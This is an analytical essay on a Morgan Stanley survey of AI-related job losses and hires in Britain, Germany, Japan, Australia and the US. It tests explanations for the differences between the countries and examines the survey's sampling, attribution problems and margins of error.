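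Citing Bloomberg, Parisi (2026) wrote in *AI is replacing more jobs in the UK than in other countries* that some British companies were hiring less so that they could invest in AI. The Bloomberg story reprinted by Insurance Journal reports the low hiring but not this motive. Her explanation fits the British figures better than Hinds's, because it would reduce hiring without requiring more cuts. But German firms have to pay for their AI too, and there is no sign that British firms spent more on it.

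### Did investors reward job cuts?

Morgan Stanley's European strategists use changes in staff numbers to help pick shares. They compare the fifth of European companies that reduced headcount most with the fifth whose headcount grew most relative to other companies. Shares in the first group have done better, and Fletcher concluded that investors "are rewarding efficiency". Managers who expect a higher share price when headcount falls have a reason to leave jobs unfilled, especially if they are paid partly in shares.

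Byrd and colleagues report the strength of this pattern as a Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return by how much that return fluctuates. The ratio has been 0.61 since 1990. For the latest two years, it is 2.14 in their chart, which is very high, but 1.3 in their text. It was −0.84 in 1990–92, so companies that reduced headcount did worse in those years.

The strategists also did not apply the measure to some highly profitable companies and sectors, including defence. European defence companies have been expanding and their shares have risen sharply, so leaving them out probably makes job cuts look more rewarding than they were.

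Even if the pattern is real, it may not mean that investors like job cuts in themselves. A company with a good new product or better machinery might need fewer staff and also see its shares rise. The strategists linked the pattern to tight labour markets and Europe's difficult demographics. Needing fewer people is an advantage when staff are scarce, but staff were not especially scarce in Britain in late 2025, when unemployment was above 5%.

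The bigger problem with this explanation is that the calculation covers European companies as a group, and Morgan Stanley has not published separate results for Britain and Germany. If investors put the same pressure on companies in both countries, that pressure cannot explain why British firms reported twice the net job loss of German ones. Fletcher also noted that European companies using AI trade at lower valuations than similar American companies, which might add to the pressure for quick savings, but this too applies to Europe as a whole.

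The results by company size don't fit this explanation very well either. Pressure from the stock market should be strongest at the largest companies, many of which are listed. Yet firms with more than 10,000 employees did only slightly worse than average. The largest losses were at firms with 501 to 1,000 employees, many of which have no publicly traded shares.

### Did AI spread faster in Britain?

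The bank's European strategists offered another explanation in May 2026, after the second wave. According to Pound Sterling Live, they thought the results probably reflected a faster spread of AI and a stronger corporate focus on productivity, particularly in software and banking. They may have been explaining Britain's large productivity gain in that wave rather than its job losses, because their view appears in the article straight after the figures for that gain. The bank's report did not identify one definitive reason for Britain's result, according to the same article.

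AlphaWise interviewed only firms that already used AI, so a country's adoption rate can't directly affect that country's survey result. AI has still spread quickly among British firms. Office for National Statistics figures reported in *AI adoption rises in UK without widespread job losses* (Mitchell, 2026) show that use among businesses with ten or more employees rose from about 12% in late 2023 to 35%. In the British Chambers of Commerce surveys that Bharier and colleagues used, it rose from 23% in 2023 to 54% in January 2026.

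How deeply firms use AI could matter more. Bharier and colleagues compared firms that used only generic tools, such as ChatGPT, with firms that had bespoke systems built for their operations. About a fifth of the firms with bespoke systems had reduced their workforce because of AI in the previous twelve months, compared with about 3% of the others. Firms with bespoke systems were also roughly three times as likely to have restructured job roles. Only 65 firms in the sample had such systems, so a fifth is about 13 businesses, but the difference was statistically significant.

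If British firms in the Morgan Stanley survey used more bespoke systems than firms elsewhere, they might therefore have reported a larger loss. We would then expect them to have lost more jobs and probably gained more productivity too. In the first wave they did neither. Australian firms reported the largest productivity gain, 14%, with half of Britain's net loss.

The second part of the strategists' explanation, the focus on efficiency, is more promising. A firm that uses AI to win more business may need more staff, while one that uses it to cut costs probably won't. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley polled its own analysts on whether each company would benefit more from lower costs or higher revenue, and whether AI would change the size of its workforce. Byrd and colleagues give the answers by region, so they can be compared with the survey results.

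| Country | Region in the analyst poll | Companies expected to benefit more from lower costs (%) | Companies expected to reduce staff (%) | Net job change in the first wave (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Europe | 80 | 37 | −8 |
| Japan | Japan | 86 | 13 | −7 |
| Germany | Europe | 80 | 37 | −4 |
| Australia | Asia/Pacific | 80 | 19 | −4 |
| United States | North America | 75 | 14 | +2 |

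The cost column roughly matches the survey. Analysts were least likely to expect cost savings to dominate in North America, where firms reported a net gain in jobs, and most likely to expect this in Japan, where firms reported the second-largest loss. The staffing column matches less well, because analysts expected staff reductions at only 13% of Japanese companies.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The highest and lowest cost figures are only 11 points apart, and they are analysts' predictions, not records of what companies did. The regions are also broad. Australia is a small part of Asia/Pacific, and Britain and Germany share one European figure.

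Byrd and colleagues also have evidence against the idea that European companies focus more on efficiency than American ones. They counted how often companies mentioned "efficiency" and "productivity" in connection with AI on investor calls and at similar events. European companies did so more often than before, but still less often than American ones. However, companies can talk about efficiency without cutting costs, and American executives may just talk more about AI in general.

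### Does Britain have more jobs that AI can do?

AI is good at office work, and Britain has a lot of office workers. The CHRO Association suggested that a workforce "heavily concentrated in administrative and professional services roles" could be one reason for slower hiring in Britain.

Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, made a similar argument about his city in a speech on 15 January 2026. He warned of "an era of mass unemployment" and said London was "at the sharpest edge of change" because so many Londoners work in finance, professional services and creative industries, according to The Express Tribune's *AI risks 'mass unemployment' in London* (2026). He also spoke of AI's "huge potential benefits". Morgan Stanley sent its survey to clients the same day, but Khan was not responding to it, as the press did not report the results until later that month.

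Brown quantified Khan's point in *AI will be big in London*. Three office-based sectors (finance and insurance, information and communication, and professional and technical services) provide 31% of London's jobs, almost twice their share across the UK, which must therefore be around 16%.

Britain's many bankers and consultants cannot directly explain the 8% net loss, because the first wave surveyed businesses such as supermarkets, hauliers and car makers, and did not cover finance or professional services. The second wave did cover banks and professional services, and the British net loss was smaller, at 6%.

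Supermarkets and hauliers employ office staff, such as buyers and payroll clerks. If British retailers had larger head offices than German ones, AI could affect a larger share of their jobs. Morgan Stanley has not published which occupations lost jobs, so readers cannot check this.

It is easier to test whether Britain's sample contained more firms from the worst-affected industries. For Britain and Germany combined, Byrd and colleagues give a net job loss of 13% in cars, 3% in transportation, and 6% to 7% in each of the other three industries. If British and German firms in the same industry had identical results, industries would differ by at most ten points, so a four-point gap between the countries would require very different samples. For example, the British sample would need a share of car companies 40 percentage points higher than the German sample's, and a share of transport companies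 40 points lower.

That is very unlikely, and Germany is better known for its car industry than Britain is. British firms probably reported worse results than German firms in the same industries.

### Do British firms lack AI skills?

Several British publications in 2026 argued that firms had the technology but not the people to use it well. The British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026) includes a chapter by University of Reading professor Nisreen Ameen titled "Britain's AI problem is not adoption. It is capability". Grant (2026) wrote in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, for the Learning and Work Institute, that British workers did not yet have the skills to adopt and scale AI successfully.

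Employers have similar worries. Half of London's businesses thought their workforce lacked the skills they needed (Hale, 2026, *Half of London's businesses say workforce are not equipped*). In November, *The sentiment seems to be 'adopt AI or die'* (Hale, 2026) reported on research that linked Britain's job losses to a lack of AI skills.

Joshua Wöhle of Mindstone, an AI training company, told IT Brief UK that a skills gap could lead to job losses because it makes firms concentrate on automation, where software takes over a task, instead of augmentation, where an employee uses software to do more. A supermarket can automate its supplier invoices without training most of its staff, but it has to train its buyers if they are to use AI to get better deals from suppliers. Automating tasks saves labour but creates little new work.

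Wöhle, whose company sells training, recommends it as a remedy, but the best British evidence doesn't show that it protects jobs. Bharier and colleagues found that 14% of firms planning to invest in AI training expected to reduce headcount, compared with 4% of firms with no such plans. They called this pattern "replace and train".

Training probably doesn't cause the cuts. A firm about to reorganise around AI is likely to need fewer but better-trained people, and the paper warns against treating the result as causal. Most firms with training plans did not expect to cut anyone, but a firm's investment in training is still weak evidence that its jobs are safe.

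A skills shortage could also explain low hiring more directly. British firms may have wanted to recruit people who could work with AI but failed to find them. That would reduce AI-related hires without increasing job losses, which would fit Britain's figures well.

But to explain the difference, the shortage would have to be worse in Britain than in Germany or Australia, and none of these publications gives comparable figures for other countries. Morgan Stanley has not published its retraining results by country either. If British firms were much worse at using AI, their productivity gains should have been clearly smaller than American ones, but they were almost the same.

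### Is it easier to dismiss staff in Britain?

Dismissal law is a plausible explanation because it differs a lot between the five countries. In 2025 most British employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, which made recent recruits fairly easy to dismiss. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has long rated Britain's rules as less strict than Germany's in its index of employment protection.

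However, the job losses in the survey don't match how strict each country's dismissal law is. The same index rates the US as less strict than Britain, and American employers can dismiss most staff at will, yet American firms lost the fewest jobs. German firms lost as many as firms in Japan, where courts make it hard to dismiss permanent employees. Easy dismissal therefore can't be a general explanation, and Japanese firms reported a large net loss of 7% without it.

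One reason may be that about half of the lost positions were jobs that employers left unfilled after workers departed. Employers can leave jobs unfilled even where the law makes it hard to dismiss people.

German firms made more AI-related hires than British firms. We would expect the opposite if Germany's stricter laws discouraged employers from recruiting people they could not easily dismiss.

### Which explanations fit all five countries?

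A focus on cutting costs fits the differences between countries best, because it is consistent with both the American job gain and the large Japanese job loss. Investor pressure could help explain why European firms did worse than American ones, but there is no evidence that it was stronger in Britain than in Germany. Faster adoption of AI fits the second wave's productivity figures better than the first wave's job losses.

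Britain's low hiring could reflect a shortage of AI skills or employers hiring less to pay for AI, but there is no evidence that either was more common there. Hinds's account of hasty boards could explain only the difference between Britain and the US. The number of office jobs in the wider economy can't explain the first wave, and the countries don't rank in the order their dismissal laws would suggest. None of these explanations accounts for the gap between Britain and Germany, so higher labour costs remain the best-supported reason for at least part of it.

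## Why did American firms report a gain, and what explains Japan, Germany and Australia?

British factors alone don't explain the ten-point gap between Britain and the United States. Fletcher attributed the American net gain to AI-related hiring, but American firms differed from those in the other countries more in how few jobs they lost than in how many people they hired.

### What did American firms hire people to do?

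The American executives' most common goals for AI were to raise productivity, personalise their dealings with customers and get insights from data faster, according to Fletcher. They also used it for search, writing content, dashboards and virtual agents. Personalisation is mainly a way to sell more, and if a supermarket's personalised offers bring in more orders, it may need more people to pack them. Fletcher didn't list the goals or uses in the other countries, though, so firms there may have used AI in similar ways.

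Morgan Stanley also expects AI to create jobs for chief AI officers, governance staff who handle data rules and information security, supply-chain analysts in consumer businesses, and engineers who predict when machines will need repair (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Morgan Stanley predicts AI won’t let you retire early*). Supermarkets, hospitals and hauliers could all employ such people, but not in the numbers that the survey implies. If an American firm with 1,000 positions matched the survey, it would have hired 190 people because of AI in one year, but it needs only one chief AI officer and perhaps a few dozen specialists.

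Most of the 190 must have had more ordinary jobs. AI may have helped the firm grow, or executives may have counted any recruit whose work involves AI. Morgan Stanley has not published what the new employees did, so both explanations are guesses.

### Were the new jobs in firms that build AI?

In March 2026 the bank named skilled trades, training, and the supervision of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human help) as three areas where AI was increasing demand for workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Morgan Stanley sees AI jobs surge in 3 areas related to AI*). It called the shortage of electricians and construction workers especially serious. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, said data-centre construction was short of thousands of skilled workers.

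Those electricians help build AI systems, whereas the survey covered companies that use AI. The construction boom therefore can't have added much directly to the 2% gain, except perhaps at a few property developers. Jobs at training companies such as Coursera can't have added much directly either.

Supervising AI agents is more relevant. C.H. Robinson, a freight broker, has told its employees that they will manage procedures and context for AI agents instead of running operations directly. But this changes existing jobs more than it adds new ones. In the survey, a dispatcher who learned to supervise agents should have counted as retrained or redeployed, not as a new hire.

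Most of the companies in the bank's March discussions talked about growing without adding staff. Snowflake, a data software company, cut about 200 jobs in one quarter and added a net total of only 37 workers while its revenue grew by 30%. The bank said companies were "increasingly allowing natural attrition to reduce staffing needs", which sounds more like the British survey result than the American one.

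### Does the American gain fit the employment data?

American office employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes these figures from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The report estimates that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–19 trend would have produced, mostly because employers did not hire people in the first place. High interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the shortfall, according to the report.

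The five surveyed industries employ many people in shops, warehouses, lorries and clinics, so much of their workforce was in the part of the economy that was growing. These industries could therefore show a small net gain even if office jobs were scarce. But AI is unlikely to account for the 4.4 million.

A Morgan Stanley analysis in November 2026 found that employment had begun to fall in the American industries most exposed to AI. Output per employee across the economy rose by 2.4% in the year to the second quarter, and 12 highly exposed industries contributed 2.0 points of that, according to *AI是引擎还是杀手？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina. Software and data-processing companies were cutting jobs faster while their output grew strongly. Job cuts had also sped up at banks and mortgage lenders. The analysts thought AI was probably involved in both cases, but described the effect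 as micro rather than macro.

The first wave of the survey covered none of those industries, so the November analysis doesn't contradict the 2% gain. But it weakens the argument that companies close to AI development are generally creating jobs, because software companies, many of which build AI products, were shrinking while computer manufacturers were hiring faster.

Goldman Sachs reached a similar view. Its August research found that AI was affecting hiring in "a narrow set of industries and workers", and by October its analysts saw the effects spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. If the effects keep spreading, the American gain may prove limited to one year.

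### Why did American firms lose fewer jobs?

Morgan Stanley has not explained this part of the American result, so any explanation is an inference. Economic growth is the obvious candidate, since a firm with rising sales can use the time AI saves to serve more customers. The American economy grew faster than the British, German and Japanese economies during the survey year. But Australian firms lost 24% of positions even though Australia's economy also grew by about 2%.

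American firms may instead have saved money on pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people did with the AI model Claude. In the occupations that used it most, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. They concluded that employers were benefiting from AI through lower pay growth rather than job cuts. An employer that can do this has less reason to cut staff. The study covers only the US, so it can't show that American employers do this more than British or Japanese ones.

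The mix of firm sizes could also matter, since results ranged from a net gain of 4% at the smallest firms to a net loss of 15% at those with 501 to 1,000 employees. To explain the whole six-point gap between the US and the all-country average, the smallest firms' share of the American sample would have to be about 32 percentage points higher than their share of the full sample, and the 501-to-1,000 group's share 32 points lower. That is unlikely, but a smaller difference in the mix could explain a point or two.

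### Why was Japan's loss almost as large as Britain's?

Japanese firms reported a net job loss of 7% even though Japan is short of workers. Neither Morgan Stanley nor the Japanese press seems to have published an explanation.

The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* suggests that AI should eliminate fewer jobs in Japan than elsewhere. Japanese companies tend to hire people for a long career rather than a particular job, and move them between departments. In finance, 12.9% of Japanese workers at firms using AI knew of a colleague who had lost a job because of it, compared with 20.4% in the other countries surveyed. In manufacturing the shares were almost the same, at 15.0% and 14.7%.

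The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the OECD compared answers about people who had lost their jobs, while Morgan Stanley also counted jobs that firms left empty. Earlier OECD case studies in eight countries found that firms reduced affected jobs mostly by not replacing people who left or by moving staff. Some also slowed their hiring in case the AI did not work well enough.

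Retirements alone probably don't explain Japan's net loss of 7%. If people work for about 40 years, roughly one in 40 retires each year, which is 2.5% of staff. Even a rate of 4%, for an older workforce, would be well short of 7%.

Japanese firms reported hiring 17% and losing 24%, a net loss of 7%. About 15% of Japanese employees leave their employer in a typical year, so a firm that made no AI-related hires could shrink by 7% without dismissing anyone if it left about half of those jobs empty. Leaving all of them empty would account for only about 15 of the 24 points that firms reported losing. Unless executives overstated the total, firms must have abolished the other nine points of jobs while people still held them. Those people may have moved to another department, and some executives may still have counted their old jobs as eliminated.

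The labour shortage might even have increased the reported loss. A haulier that can't find a new dispatcher may buy software to do the work and then report the job as not backfilled because of AI. Nobody would lose a job, which fits Japan's low unemployment rate. A shortage of applicants could also have limited AI-related hiring.

The evidence is better that Japanese companies focus on saving labour. 田村, 山口 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？*, a report from the Daiwa Institute of Research, cite a government survey of managers in early 2026. Japanese managers were more likely than American or German ones to expect generative AI to make work more efficient, but much less likely to expect it to improve products and services. A company that expects only efficiency gains has little reason to recruit, so the survey fits both the low Japanese hiring figure and Morgan Stanley's poll of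 its own analysts.

According to the Daiwa report, only 1.9% of Japanese firms had built AI into their core operations in 2024, the lowest share in the G7. Morgan Stanley probably defined AI users more loosely, but Japanese firms with more than a year's experience of AI may still be an unusual group. If the early users were the firms most desperate to save labour, they would report larger job losses than a typical Japanese company.

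Japanese firms reported a 7% job loss without the British tax rise, which limits how much of Britain's loss we can attribute to British conditions. If low hiring has the same cause in both countries, the best candidate is a focus on cutting costs. But the causes may differ, as British firms may have hired little because staff had become more expensive, and Japanese firms because they couldn't find any.

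### Did weak car sales cause Germany's loss?

Germany's net loss of 4% needs explaining even though it matches the all-country average, because the American gain raises that average. Germany did better than the average loss of 5.75% across the four countries other than the US.

Fletcher suggested that weak sales and AI-driven cost cutting might both have contributed to the 13% net job loss at European car companies. Morgan Stanley has not published a separate figure for German car companies. If they also had a 13% net loss and made up a fifth of the German sample, they would account for 2.6 points of Germany's 4-point loss, and the other German firms would have an average net loss of just under 2%. Car companies could therefore explain most of the German result, but nobody outside the bank can check either assumption.

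The second wave offers some support, since German firms reported a net gain of 1% in a set of industries that did not include cars. But those industries differ from the first five in many other ways, so the improvement may be unrelated to the car industry.

German firms also made more AI-related hires than British or Japanese firms. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026), writing for the data company S&P Global, found that German businesses had added AI developers and managers to introduce the technology, while cutting administrative and marketing jobs. One electrical manufacturer was setting up a team in its purchasing department to handle AI and train other employees, which requires staff before it saves any money. Companies in Germany thought 38% of their recent AI projects were on course to pay for themselves within a year, compared with 46% across all countries. This fits Germany's productivity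 gain being the smallest in Morgan Stanley's survey, and makes it more plausible that weak sales caused some of the job losses that German executives blamed on AI.

### Why didn't Australia's large productivity gain cost more jobs?

If the Australian productivity gain of 14% and net job loss of 4% both applied to the whole firm, output must have risen by about 9% (1.14 × 0.96 = 1.094), a rate few supermarkets or hauliers reach.

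*Global AI job shake-up*, an article on the Australian human-resources site HCAMag, describes Australia as relatively protected from job losses but at risk from slow adoption. It cites a PwC survey in which 12% of Australian chief executives said their companies used AI extensively in products and services, compared with 19% worldwide. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for the results of firms that already used AI, and it is hard to reconcile with their large productivity gain.

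The same HCAMag article also reports PwC's finding that almost half of Australian chief executives were very or extremely confident that revenue would grow over the next year, compared with 30% globally. The article does not make the connection, but this confidence might explain why Australian firms hired more than Japanese firms after losing the same share of jobs, since firms that expect to grow have a reason to recruit.

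Australian economists do not appear to have published any comment on the bank's figure, but their own findings are much milder. For *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), Australia's central bank, the RBA, interviewed 105 mostly large firms between June and August 2025, within the period that Morgan Stanley's survey covered. Two-thirds had adopted AI, but nearly 40% of all the firms used it only minimally, typically to summarise emails or do research. Few reported a material productivity gain from AI. Firms had mostly moved workers displaced by technology into other jobs with a little retraining. About half expected AI to reduce their headcount slightly over the next three years.

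The central bank's sample included many firms with little experience of AI, so we should expect smaller effects than in Morgan Stanley's. Still, its finding that "few" firms had material gains is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's average gain of 14%. In National Australia Bank's *Australian economy getting real about AI*, chief economist Sally Auld likewise saw little sign of a broad rise in productivity, though the bank did find slower job growth in the occupations most exposed to AI. DEWR, the federal employment department, called the labour market resilient in *AI and employment in Australia* (2026).

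The Australian executives probably overestimated their productivity gain. If the true gain across the firm was nearer 5%, a net job loss of 4% would no longer seem small by comparison.

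## Can a survey like this measure jobs lost to AI?

All of Morgan Stanley's country results come from an online questionnaire, so their accuracy depends on who answered and how much they could know. The Australian executives who supplied the country's job figures, for example, probably overestimated their productivity gain.

### Are these the firms where AI cuts the most jobs?

Byrd and Fletcher treated the results as a likely worst case, because the survey left out firms that don't use AI and industries where the bank expected less benefit. Including either group should bring the average closer to zero.

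"Worst case" is too strong, though. Morgan Stanley picked the industries where savings would matter most to profits, not the ones where AI does the work best. The second wave covered other industries six months later and found a larger net job loss, 5%. That may be because AI had improved in the meantime, but a worst case should still have shown the larger loss.

The survey also can't detect jobs lost at a firm's competitors. Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to set prices and takes customers from a local grocer, which closes. The chain may report new AI-related hires, while the grocer, which never used AI, is not in the sample. The survey also leaves out jobs at companies that build AI systems, so it could overstate or understate net job losses.

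Selection may also have differed between countries. The survey covered only firms that had used AI for at least a year. Those would be a broad range of firms in a country where AI is common, but a small, unusual group where it is rare, as may have happened in Japan.

Morgan Stanley has not said how AlphaWise found the executives, but its job advertisements give an idea of how the unit works. *Consumer Insights and Survey Analyst / Associate* (2021) lists designing samples and monitoring fieldwork among an AlphaWise researcher's duties. *Market Research*, posted two months before the interviews, describes programming online questionnaires and working with outside vendors during data collection.

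Those vendors probably keep panels of people who answer business surveys, usually for a fee. If so, the respondents chose to take part, and executives with a lot to say about AI may have been more likely to accept. A panel company also can't easily verify that someone who claims to run a haulage firm's operations really does.

### Can a growing firm report a loss?

A firm's net job change in the survey can move in the opposite direction from its total headcount. In an invented example, a British firm and an American firm each match their country's survey results, but the British firm also wins a delivery contract and hires 14 drivers, while the American firm loses a customer and cuts ten jobs.

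| | British firm | American firm |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at the start of the year | 100 | 100 |
| Jobs lost because of AI | −23 | −17 |
| Hires because of AI | +15 | +19 |
| Changes unrelated to AI | +14 | −10 |
| Jobs at the end of the year | 106 | 92 |
| Net job change in the survey | −8% | +2% |

Without either executive making a mistake, the survey would show a loss for the British firm, which grew by 6%, and a gain for the American firm, which shrank by 8%.

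Real companies show a similar mismatch. De Lima and colleagues found that 83% of companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies around the world, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. In their own survey, the share of large firms reporting AI-related job losses was only 8 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. They concluded that other causes were probably at least as important as AI in many cases.

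The table also depends on the executive being able to tell which changes had nothing to do with AI. If AI-planned routes let the British firm offer a lower price and win the contract, the 14 drivers should arguably count as AI-related hires. The firm would then report a net gain of 6% instead of a net loss of 8%.

### Can executives tell which jobs AI removed?

To say that AI eliminated a job at the firm, an executive has to judge whether the job would still exist without AI. That is fairly easy if the firm bought a program to process invoices and dismissed the two clerks who used to do it, but much harder if eight people left during a year of poor sales and the firm replaced only three.

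In January 2026, eight days before Morgan Stanley sent its report to clients, the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that companies were blaming AI for too many job cuts, a practice often called AI washing. Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) accepts that AI may already be eliminating jobs in some vulnerable sectors, but finds no sign of firms replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

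Blaming AI for layoffs "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past overhiring, according to the passages quoted in ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI*. In *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, said that companies' announcements often turn out to describe work they expect AI to do but that it isn't doing yet.

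Oxford Economics also looked at the reasons American employers gave for job cuts. The *Challenger Report* (2025), from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, attributes 54,694 planned cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 and 245,086 to market and economic conditions. AI accounted for about 4.5% of all announced cuts. Both figures are small beside the 1.5 million to 1.8 million Americans who lose a job in a typical month.

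Oxford Economics also cited productivity. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have been growing faster, and in most countries it wasn't. Oxford Economics added that this could change quickly if AI kept improving and firms adopted it fast.

The layoff figures did change quickly. In May 2026 employers cited AI for 38,579 of the 97,006 job cuts announced in the US, or 40%, more than any other reason, according to CME Group (2026). That makes the 4.5% out of date, but it doesn't rule out AI washing. Challenger counts the reasons employers give, so its figure would rise if AI replaced more workers or if more employers used AI as an excuse.

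Executives' motive to impress investors should be weaker in the AlphaWise survey, because Morgan Stanley published only combined results, so no executive could raise their company's share price through their answers. But an executive who had approved a large AI budget might still want to believe that it was saving labour. Answering a questionnaire about AI also makes people think of AI when they try to remember why a post is empty.

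However, executives don't always blame AI for job losses when asked. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) compares two rounds of the consultancy's global survey. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year. A year later only 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Since most respondents were willing to report a small effect, Morgan Stanley's much larger numbers are harder to dismiss as a habit of blaming AI. The gap between the two surveys also gives reason to doubt that Morgan Stanley's numbers are typical.

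Oxford Economics also described a kind of job loss that is partly due to AI, in which a firm cuts its wage budget to pay for AI experiments before the AI can do anyone's work. An executive could fairly report such a job as eliminated because of AI, so the survey's losses may include some jobs that no software has taken over.

#### Jobs that AI removes without anyone noticing

AI can also reduce employment without anyone announcing it. In an interview for S&P Global in September 2024, the head of human resources at a North American energy company said the firm was "not laying off people". It had planned to recruit 100 people, but was starting with 30 and expected to stop at 50.

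A count of layoffs would never include those 50 missing jobs. Morgan Stanley's net job change would probably omit them too, because the formula covers jobs that firms eliminated or did not backfill, and nobody had ever held these. In this respect, the survey probably understates AI's effect.

Asking workers doesn't solve the problem. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed Americans in summer 2026 and described the results in *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Fortune, 2026). About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI.

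These numbers are much smaller than the 17% of positions that American firms in the AlphaWise survey said they had lost in a single year. But the poll covered workers at all kinds of employers, including those that don't use AI, and excluded people who were out of work. When a job is left empty after a retirement, there is no laid-off worker to report the loss. Dixon also points out that workers can't be sure whether AI caused a change in their job.

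American firms reported AI-related hires equal to 19% of positions in one year, while workers surveyed by Dixon reported about a third of that over three and a half years. Dixon asked only about new kinds of job, such as AI data labeller, so the gap suggests that executives counted many people in ordinary jobs as AI-related hires.

#### How much would wrong attributions matter?

Net job change is a small difference between two large numbers, hires and losses, so a modest error in either can change it a lot. Britain's net loss would be zero if all the hires were caused by AI but about a third of the losses were not (8 ÷ 23 = 35%). For Germany and Australia, the share of losses is only a sixth. The American net gain would disappear if about one in ten of the AI-related hires had nothing to do with AI.

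If executives in every country exaggerated by the same proportion, the countries would still rank in the same order, but the gaps between them would be smaller. For example, if the true losses and hires were half those reported, Britain would have a net loss of 4% and the US a net gain of 1%, a gap of five points instead of ten.

Equal exaggeration isn't guaranteed, since British executives may have blamed AI for some of the jobs lost to the payroll tax rise.

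### Could the mix of firms create a gap between countries?

Net job change differed by 11 points between the best and worst industries and by 19 points between firm sizes, so a country's result depends partly on which firms were in its sample.

The survey by De Lima and colleagues independently supports the difference between small and large firms. Among small firms, the share expecting AI to increase their headcount over the next year was 3 percentage points higher than the share expecting a reduction. Among large firms, the share expecting a reduction was 13 points higher than the share expecting an increase. These figures count firms, so they don't mean that large firms expected to lose 13% of their jobs.

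The earlier S&P Global report suggests a reason. Large companies tend to have specialised jobs, so software that can do one task may cover most of a job. At a ten-person firm, whoever sends the invoices probably also answers the phone and orders supplies, so automating the invoices leaves them plenty to do. Automation also brings a better financial return at larger scale.

This could distort a comparison even between two countries where AI has exactly the same effect. For example, small firms in both might have a net gain of 4% and larger firms a net loss of 15%, but the survey company might manage to interview a different mix of firms in each.

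| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms in the sample | 70 | 50 |
| Larger firms in the sample | 30 | 50 |
| Average net job change | −1.7% | −5.5% |

The second country appears to have lost almost four points more, about the same as the published gap between Britain and Germany. I chose the two size groups with the most extreme results, so a real sample would need a bigger imbalance to produce the same gap.

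Weighting can correct this. If small firms actually make up 60% of the firms in each country, the analyst gives them 60% of the influence on each average, however many of them answered. Both countries then come out at −3.6% (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 15), and the false gap disappears. Researchers can also plan for the problem by using stratified samples, which set out to cover each type of firm. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) drew almost 6,000 executives from such samples.

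Morgan Stanley has not said whether it weighted its results. The published numbers are weak evidence that the sample was uneven or that the bank did weight it. Averaging the five industries' combined results for Britain and Germany equally gives a net loss of about 7%, while averaging the two countries' results equally gives 6%. Rounding could just about explain the difference, but more likely the European sample had relatively few car companies, or more British firms than German ones.

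Results for the same industry also differed between regions. European real estate firms reported a net loss of 6% to 7%, while real estate firms across all five countries had a net gain of 1%. If the five countries counted equally, real estate firms in the US, Japan and Australia must have averaged a net gain of about 6%. So matching the industries in each sample would not remove all the differences between countries.

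The meaning of "4% of jobs" also depends on whether AlphaWise weighted firms by size. Suppose one firm has 20 employees and a net gain of 4%, and another has 800 employees and a net loss of 15%. The average of the two percentages is a net loss of 5.5%, but together the firms have lost about 119 of their 820 jobs, or 14.5%. If AlphaWise gave every firm the same weight, its 4% is an average across firms and could differ widely from the percentage of all jobs lost.

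### Which gaps are larger than chance would produce?

Even with a perfectly balanced sample, repeating the survey with different firms would give a slightly different answer. If the interviews were split evenly among the five countries, each national average would come from about 187 firms.

An average like this varies more by chance when firms differ more from one another, and Morgan Stanley has not published how much they differ. I will assume a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which would put the net job change at roughly two-thirds of British firms between −28% and +12%. This seems reasonable because the averages for different size groups are as much as 19 points apart.

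The usual 95% margin of error for one country is:

**1.96 × 20 ÷ √187 = 2.9 points**

Britain's 8% loss could then plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 11%. The margin of error for the gap between two countries is larger, at 4.1 points (2.9 × √2), because both averages are uncertain.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Larger than the 4.1-point margin? | Gap exceeds the margin if the standard deviation is below |
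|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Japan | 1 | No | 5 |
| Japan and Germany or Australia | 3 | No | 15 |
| Britain and Germany or Australia | 4 | Just short | 20 |
| Germany or Australia and the US | 6 | Yes | 30 |
| Japan and the US | 9 | Yes | 44 |
| Britain and the US | 10 | Yes | 49 |

The last column shows how much the results depend on my assumption. The one-point gap between Britain and Japan would be meaningful only if firms were very similar. If firms vary by 20 points, as I assumed, the chance that Britain's loss was really larger than Japan's is only about two in three. The gap between Britain and the US would still be clear if firms varied more than twice that much.

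The US differs clearly from the other four countries, though the order of those four is uncertain. Britain had the largest loss in the sample, but this is weak evidence about British firms in general.

The second wave makes the gap between Britain and Germany more credible, because Britain again did worse than Germany, this time by seven points according to Pound Sterling Live. The average gap over the two waves is 5.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points on the same assumptions. But Germany's result improved by five points when the survey covered different industries, so neither wave should be read as describing a whole country.

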